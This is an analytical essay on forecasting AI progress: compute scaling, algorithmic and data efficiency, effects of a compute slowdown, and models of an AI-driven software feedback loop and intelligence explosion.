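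Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of mixture-of-experts models that grow in line with historical compute. If the twofold gain is constant, the correct figure for the models' annual efficiency growth is 63% compared with LSTMs and zero compared with ordinary transformers.

The gain per OOM, b, therefore depends on the base year. If those 4 OOMs raised the model's score by 40 points, b is 10 points per OOM in transformer units and about 7 in LSTM units. Either unit works if the forecaster measures g in the same one, but a forecaster who takes b from one study and g from another can mix units without noticing. For a single design, the line is straight in both units because changing units only stretches the axis, but the line would bend if the history included the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

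Scale dependence also makes it harder to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. In the two-variable example, there was one true split between them, even if nobody could find it. If the transformer improves efficiency more at larger scales, part of the gain comes from the transformer and the added compute jointly. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A forecaster who attributes the whole 21,400-fold gain to research effort will expect far too much from research alone.

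### Better data and borrowed ability

"Algorithmic progress" usually means whatever growth in compute can't explain, so it also includes better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out about six years after GPT-2, so progress of tenfold a year would make its methods a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better data would help explain this. Millidge accepts that new optimisers and reinforcement learning have recently brought real algorithmic gains, though he thinks reinforcement learning also depended on data, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success.

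Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public data collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The score came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and small models probably benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, which wouldn't show up in a small experiment.

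Most of their data collections are selected from the same archive of web pages. Developers can throw out the worst pages only once, so the next round of filtering has less to remove. The gain is permanent, but it may not keep growing at the same rate, as a forecaster assumes when extending the past rate of "algorithmic progress". Developers also spend billions of dollars on data from human experts and practice environments, and models can generate more text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow accelerating AI progress without stopping it.

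Distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, can bring even bigger reductions in compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT was no better than BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing ability, but improving on the best models still requires training a better teacher. This is one reason why catch-up is so much faster than progress at the frontier, and why Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate.

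### Stacking the multipliers

Forecasters often multiply several growth rates to estimate the growth of effective compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start with physical training compute, which grows about 4.5-fold a year. Threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency brings the total to 13.5-fold. They then multiply by another three for "post-training enhancements" such as tools, better prompting and synthetic data, and conclude that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. The product of the three rates is 40.5, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year.

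The last factor is the weakest. It comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. The factors can also overlap:

- Estimates of recent training compute are partly guesses, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that assumptions about efficiency may have influenced them.
- The threefold algorithmic figure covers only pretraining. A forecaster who updates it to the sixfold estimate from test scores, which already includes some gains from post-training, and keeps the extra threefold counts those gains twice and arrives at 81-fold.
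- If algorithms save more at larger scales, some of the threefold growth in efficiency happened because compute grew 4.5-fold.
- Separate gains may not multiply. The 2025 data and the 2025 recipe should together have cut compute 44-fold in Patel and Han's experiment, but their combined figure of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years.

How much this distorts a forecast depends on the number of OOMs to be covered as well as the annual growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew by 5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 7 with post-training included. Another jump of 7 OOMs at 1.6 a year would take 4.4 years. Leaving post-training out of both numbers gives a similar result, about 5 years for 5.5 OOMs at 1.1 a year. But combining the 5.5 OOMs that exclude post-training with the rate of 1.6 a year that includes it gives 3.4 years. Aschenbrenner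 avoided this mismatch by leaving unhobbling out of both numbers.

### When a single number is good enough

Dividing progress among compute, algorithms and data matters little for a short forecast in which the inputs keep growing in the same proportions. All three rows of the first table predict 12 more points next year, because a forecaster can observe the total rate of progress without knowing how to divide it. Overlapping multipliers also cause little error in such a forecast. If g is too high, a value of b fitted to the same record will be too low, and their product will still match the past.

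The experiments also give some support to using a single multiplier over small increases in compute. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 version grows by only about 11% for each OOM of compute. Over 2 OOMs the error would be less than 25%, which is trivial compared with a range of 1 to 50. Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning may be exceptions, and nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

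The defence fails when the growth rate of one input changes, as it would in a software feedback loop. If compute stops growing, the three rows of the first table give different speeds, and the progress that used to come from running good ideas at larger scales stops too.

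## What happens to the forecast if compute growth slows?

A constant gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute produces steady progress only while developers keep multiplying their compute at the same rate. If a company's training runs double each year instead of growing fivefold, its annual gain from compute falls from 0.7 OOMs to 0.3. Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, but this effect is harder to predict.

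### How fast is compute growing?

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The recent part of the trend is much less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an interval of 1.5- to 11.8-fold for 2022 to 2024, because most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal guesses. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, from mid-2025, and there are no reliable figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

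Newer models don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, the first such drop in the GPT series. Reasoning methods had made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time while its competitors were catching up.

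Total compute at the leading companies has grown more steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. These totals include compute for training, experiments and serving customers.

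### When algorithms need compute too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They start from

H = F(A × C)

where H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F is some unknown function. Their second equation describes how algorithms improve:

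yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and X is the compute a company uses for experiments. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of A, which rises with X^λ and falls with A^β, since good ideas get harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, X^λ must grow as fast as A^β. In the long run, A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as X, measured in OOMs. If experiment compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually fade.

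Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if a tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies H by the same factor. This is the log-linear assumption again, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the measure of ability. If γ is the slope of log H against log effective compute, and training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute, then

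growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with both growth rates in OOMs a year. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. Increasing training compute alone tenfold would lengthen the time horizon 2.8-fold, which matches the flattest of the LLaMA slopes. Increasing both training and experiment compute tenfold would lengthen it 7.7-fold, once algorithmic progress had caught up.

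The model leaves out researchers, which is reasonable if chips are what limits algorithmic progress, but this rules out a software feedback loop by assumption. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human staff changes the result little. They don't run the same calculation with AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster.

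Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906, but the data levelled off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every LLaMA 3.1 model on the same text, and the amount suited some model sizes better than others. When Whitfill and colleagues instead plotted the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, calculated with the Chinchilla formula, R² rose to 0.949. A curve whose slope falls with scale fitted better still, at 0.972, though adding a parameter can't make the fit worse. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families and hints at a bend.

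The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, growth continues at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive than under the old trend.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if the slope falls with scale | 7 years |
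| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative.

Since then, growth in time horizons has sped up without a matching jump in compute growth, which weakens one of the model's two starting facts. Progress could still slow when compute growth does, because a shortage of chips might hold back research however good the ideas are.

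### From fivefold to twofold

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1 SD. Compute growth then drops to twofold a year. The table shows what happens if algorithmic progress continues as before, and if it slows by the same proportion as compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The last column gives the time AI takes to go from the level of the median professional to that of the best, which is 5 SDs higher.

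| | Compute, OOMs a year | Algorithms, OOMs a year | SDs gained a year | Median to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 4.3 years |
| Algorithms unaffected | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 6.4 years |
| Algorithms slow in step | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 9.9 years |

Overall progress slows by about a third if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and by 57% if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, these losses would be 23% and 57%. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore matters more to someone who thinks most progress comes from algorithms.

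The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If it starts two years into the climb and algorithmic progress slows in step, AI reaches the level of the best professional after 7.2 years, about three years later than without the slowdown, and 11 SDs above the median after 19 years, almost ten years later. A slowdown that barely changes the date of human-level AI could therefore double the length of the takeoff that follows.

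### What could cause a slowdown?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the chip industry, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the sales figures don't yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

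Money is already tight at this scale. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer gain share, that spending would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

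Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. If investors wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. This slowdown hasn't yet appeared at the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

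Electricity adds to these delays. AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI alone expects to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. A large power plant takes two to three years to build, even by Epoch AI's optimistic estimate.

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and that part may soon end. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI planned to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds that raw computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects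 developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

Training text could run short soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. Treating a word as one token, that is about 360 times Chinchilla's training data. If model size grows in proportion, a model trained on all of it would need about 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP, or 150 times as much compute as Grok 4. At fivefold growth per year, training compute would reach that level in a little over three years. Images, video and audio might triple the available data, which would allow about 16 more months of growth. Much of the web isn't worth training on, so the real limit could come earlier. Reinforcement learning doesn't need web text, but it does need practice environments, which developers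 can build only at a limited rate.

### What could replace the lost growth?

In the optimistic case, rising revenue pays for continued compute growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. If a company's revenue keeps tripling each year, it spends a constant share of that revenue on compute, and chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, its compute grows about 4.5-fold a year without new investors.

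Investors have also been willing to lend. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt for that programme, $34.5 billion of it for Google's TPU chips and the rest for five data centres. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU sold, agreed to cover most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to hold back compute in the near term. This is good evidence for the next year or two but weaker evidence for 2030, because the loans depend on guarantees from a few large suppliers. One of them is Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is already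 spending nearly all its cash flow.

Hardware may also improve in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Models spend much of reinforcement learning writing out answers, so chips that run models faster could also speed up training. Even if spending levelled off, companies would keep improving their models, since each year's purchases would add to the chips they already have.

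Better algorithms are the most promising replacement for compute growth, and reasoning models are the best example. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But as Ord argued, the gain took little compute only because reinforcement learning started from so little. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. A similar breakthrough would need another method that takes little compute and that developers have barely used.

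METR's review of Anthropic supports the optimists more directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the company's recent acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no sign of a major constraint from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this last conclusion, and its view of the possible constraints changed several times during the review.

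Growth in total research compute at the leading companies hasn't slowed yet, so the years since GPT-4 don't test what happens to the forecast when it does. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or growth of at most 1.6-fold a year, yet progress sped up. Over part of that period, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and each dollar bought more computing power. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments drive algorithmic progress, so compute for experiments could have made up for the small growth in final training runs.

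## What happens to the line once AI does AI research?

People have used the same straight line to predict opposite kinds of takeoff. According to one argument on LessWrong, logarithmic returns make an intelligence explosion very hard. If each gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, an AI that improves its own algorithms should soon stall. Aschenbrenner also assumed a straight line, but he expected automated researchers to add five orders of magnitude of effective compute in about a year. Both forecasts fit the line because it doesn't specify how much faster effective compute grows when smarter systems do the research.

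### From ability to research and back

Suppose hardware and human staff stay fixed, so that effective compute grows only through algorithmic efficiency, A. Ability, I, then follows

I = constant + b · log₁₀(A)

Suppose also that each extra point of ability multiplies research effort, R, by the same factor m. If m is 1.1, every point makes research 10% more productive. A tenfold increase in A adds b points, so it multiplies R by m^b. This means that

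R ∝ A^k, where k = b · log₁₀(m)

Ability rises with the logarithm of efficiency, A, and research effort rises exponentially with ability. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so research effort rises as an ordinary power of A.

Ideas also get harder to find. In the equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used to study compute slowdowns, the growth rate of A rises with R^λ and falls with A^β. Substituting for R gives

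growth rate of A ∝ A^(λk − β)

If λk is greater than β, growth speeds up as algorithms improve, without any new chips or staff. If λk is smaller, growth slows down. Dividing by β gives the condition for acceleration:

(λ/β) × b × log₁₀(m) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. The straight line gives only b, not this ratio.

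A product below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If the product is p, and chips and staff keep growing as before, each unit of progress from that growth raises research effort enough to add another p units, which add p² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − p) units, so progress eventually runs 1/(1 − p) times as fast as it would without the loop.

| Product (p) | Chips and staff keep growing | Chips and staff stay fixed |
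|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast | growth slows |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast | growth slows |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast | growth slows very gradually |
| above 1 | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition and estimate its terms from public data. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set b at 15 ECI points per OOM. The loop then sustains itself if one more ECI point makes research about 15% more productive. Compounding point by point gives nearly 17%, but the inputs aren't precise enough for the difference to matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

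They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, and when studies disagreed about whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. This makes the product about 0.56.

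Over a year, algorithmic efficiency triples, which is worth about 7 ECI points, and research effort had to triple to produce that gain. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort again, but if each point raises it by 9%, they don't quite double it.

Most of the known errors make the 9% estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point was probably rising over the period. If the whole fourfold improvement had come in the last 8 points, each of those would have added 19%, well above the threshold.

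The threshold is uncertain too. Anson Ho guesses that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1. If nothing else changed, the threshold would fall below 8% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But faster algorithmic progress also means that the measured gains in ability came from more OOMs, so b must be smaller. With the LLaMA slope of 9 points per OOM, the threshold returns to about 13%. A forecaster who raises the rate of algorithmic progress without lowering b can therefore wrongly conclude that the loop already sustains itself.

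Cunningham and colleagues also treat better algorithms as equivalent to extra chips, an assumption that fails if algorithms save more compute at larger scales. In their extreme example, ability depends on compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so with fixed chips it stops rising once algorithmic efficiency matches compute. They add that researchers may have found so many algorithms that save more at larger scales because compute kept growing, and that a developer with fixed chips might look for different ones.

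Even a real acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the compute used by that step would double efficiency, and then the gains would stop. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

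Acceleration could also be limited to skills that help with AI research, such as coding and optimisation, while other skills kept improving at their old pace. The calibration also omits the revenue that better AI earns, which buys more chips. This could push a loop above the threshold even if software alone would not, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

### Do logarithmic returns prevent an explosion?

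The LessWrong argument mistakenly relies on researchers' productivity staying the same while each gain in ability requires more compute. If each gain multiplies research effort enough to outweigh both the extra compute required and the scarcity of new ideas, the next gain arrives sooner.

The argument does work if each point of ability adds a fixed amount to research effort instead of a fixed percentage. Effort then rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, and the percentage gain from each further point shrinks towards zero. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, growth eventually slows whatever the value of b. A defender of the argument would need to show that ability helps research in this weaker way. Recent history suggests otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

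A feedback loop doesn't require smarter researchers, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run AI. If AI can do all of the research, halving the compute that each copy needs doubles the number of researchers on the same chips. This doubling doesn't depend on the logarithmic relationship between compute and intelligence.

### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months for it, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing.

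Now suppose that each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the one before. The second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite in the toy model, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

This example also shows that returns can stay logarithmic, and the line straight, during an explosion. If training efficiency improves at the same pace, the first OOM takes 4.9 months, the second 1.9 months and the third about three weeks. At 1 SD per OOM, AI gains 1 SD in each of those periods.

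Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Full automation makes the condition for acceleration simpler. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought collected estimates of r from several kinds of software.

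| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI. The estimate for algorithms in general divides 28% yearly growth in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that efficiency figures don't include, such as better scaffolding and new abilities, and reached a range of roughly 1 to 4. They halved it to about 0.5 to 2 because all the historical progress came while researchers' computing power was growing. The adjustments are guesses, and the threshold of 1 is one doubling from either end of the final range. Their conclusion that an explosion is "at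 least decently likely" is fair, but the estimates hardly favour it over a fizzle.

Software could improve quickly even if progress is slowing. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation cuts the time for software to double from about six months to one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, those doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

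Newer estimates of r are slightly higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

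No matter how many researchers AI supplies, they would still have to share the same chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research.

Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When σ is above 1, careful thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion requires only that the return to research exceed 1. When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier, which they find fairly implausible.

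They collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all, and got two contradictory estimates of σ. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

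The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so much larger that an experiment at the frontier still got more expensive. The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because better algorithms also improve the leading model, and a useful experiment has to keep up with it. Forethought's best reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

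The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Their estimates would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed over time, they could be badly wrong, especially the second. The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. In one of their checks, a different method lowers it to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

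The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which supplied the "automated coder" milestone, treats coding and judgement separately. It first converts effective compute into a coding time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon can take the same amount of effective compute as the last, or less. AI becomes an automated coder when the horizon reaches a chosen length. Until then, AI takes over a growing share of the coding. This lets a company run more experiments, but only up to a point, because coding can't fully replace compute.

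Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, improves separately. In the model, it rises with the logarithm of effective compute, on a scale based on the differences between human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so progress can accelerate even when the number of experiments barely grows.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the disputed gain per OOM. Suppose, for illustration, that each SD of taste doubled the value of an experiment. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, a tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply research effort by 2.3, and taste alone would sustain the loop only if the return to research were above 2.8. At 3.3 SDs, the figure behind the proposal of 50 IQ points, research effort would grow almost tenfold, and a return just above 1 would be enough. Taste is much harder to measure than coding, so forecasters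 have little data for choosing between these values.

### Faster than exponential, without an infinite peak

In many models of the software feedback loop, any growth that accelerates reaches infinity on a particular date, as it did after eight months in Forethought's toy model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote, depends heavily on how the models treat time.

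In the usual equation, growth per year is proportional to A^r, where A now stands for any measure of an AI system's ability and r is an exponent. Growth is exponential if r = 1, and the curve has a vertical asymptote if r is above 1. Other equations can give growth that is faster than any exponential but finite on every date, as happens when growth per year is proportional to A × log(A). In continuous models, such growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases.

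Growth that stays finite at every date becomes much more common once the model includes the time needed to build each new system. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own ability, so ability goes from 10 to 110 and then to 12,210. A continuous version of this process reaches infinity in finite time. But if every generation takes a year, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date, so ability remains finite however large the steps become.

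An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. Ability must also grow without limit, but a constant gain of one point per generation would be enough.

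Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same, and a new pretraining run takes months. Eth and Davidson had suggested that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the run three times shorter and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but he expects training time to reach a minimum.

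We can add such a minimum to Forethought's toy model. Suppose each doubling of efficiency needs a new generation of AI, and no generation takes less than a month. The first three doublings still take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and every later one takes a month. After eight months, efficiency has risen 64-fold, whereas in the original model it would have become infinite. The minimum removes the asymptote, but efficiency still rises about 1,000-fold (3 OOMs) in a year.

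Ord similarly expects progress to start at the exponential rate set by human researchers and accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. He expects it then to settle into a much faster exponential, and to level off as it approaches some limit on algorithms, hardware, data or intelligence itself. He stresses that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

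### Does the answer depend on the units?

The shape of a progress curve depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly a straight line when measured in Elo ratings but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Whether a curve has a vertical asymptote depends much less on the choice of scale. If effective compute went to infinity on some date, its logarithm would too, so measuring ability on a logarithmic scale can't rule out a runaway loop. This is another problem for the LessWrong argument.

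The exception is a measure that can become infinite while broader ability stays finite. If an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could behave like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Even infinite effective compute might not be enough for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

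He also argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period, unless they assume a particular equation. Growth that looks too weak now can become strong enough later, or the other way around. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but the balance could change as AI takes over more of the research. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed fits both a loop that stays below the threshold and the early part of one that will cross it. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

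### How close is the threshold?

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 coauthors, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. This doesn't require a vertical asymptote, so Ord's argument doesn't count against it.

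They find that the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion and that the evidence on compute is mixed. Based on limited data, they think a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. They have even less evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence about how much long training runs would slow the loop.

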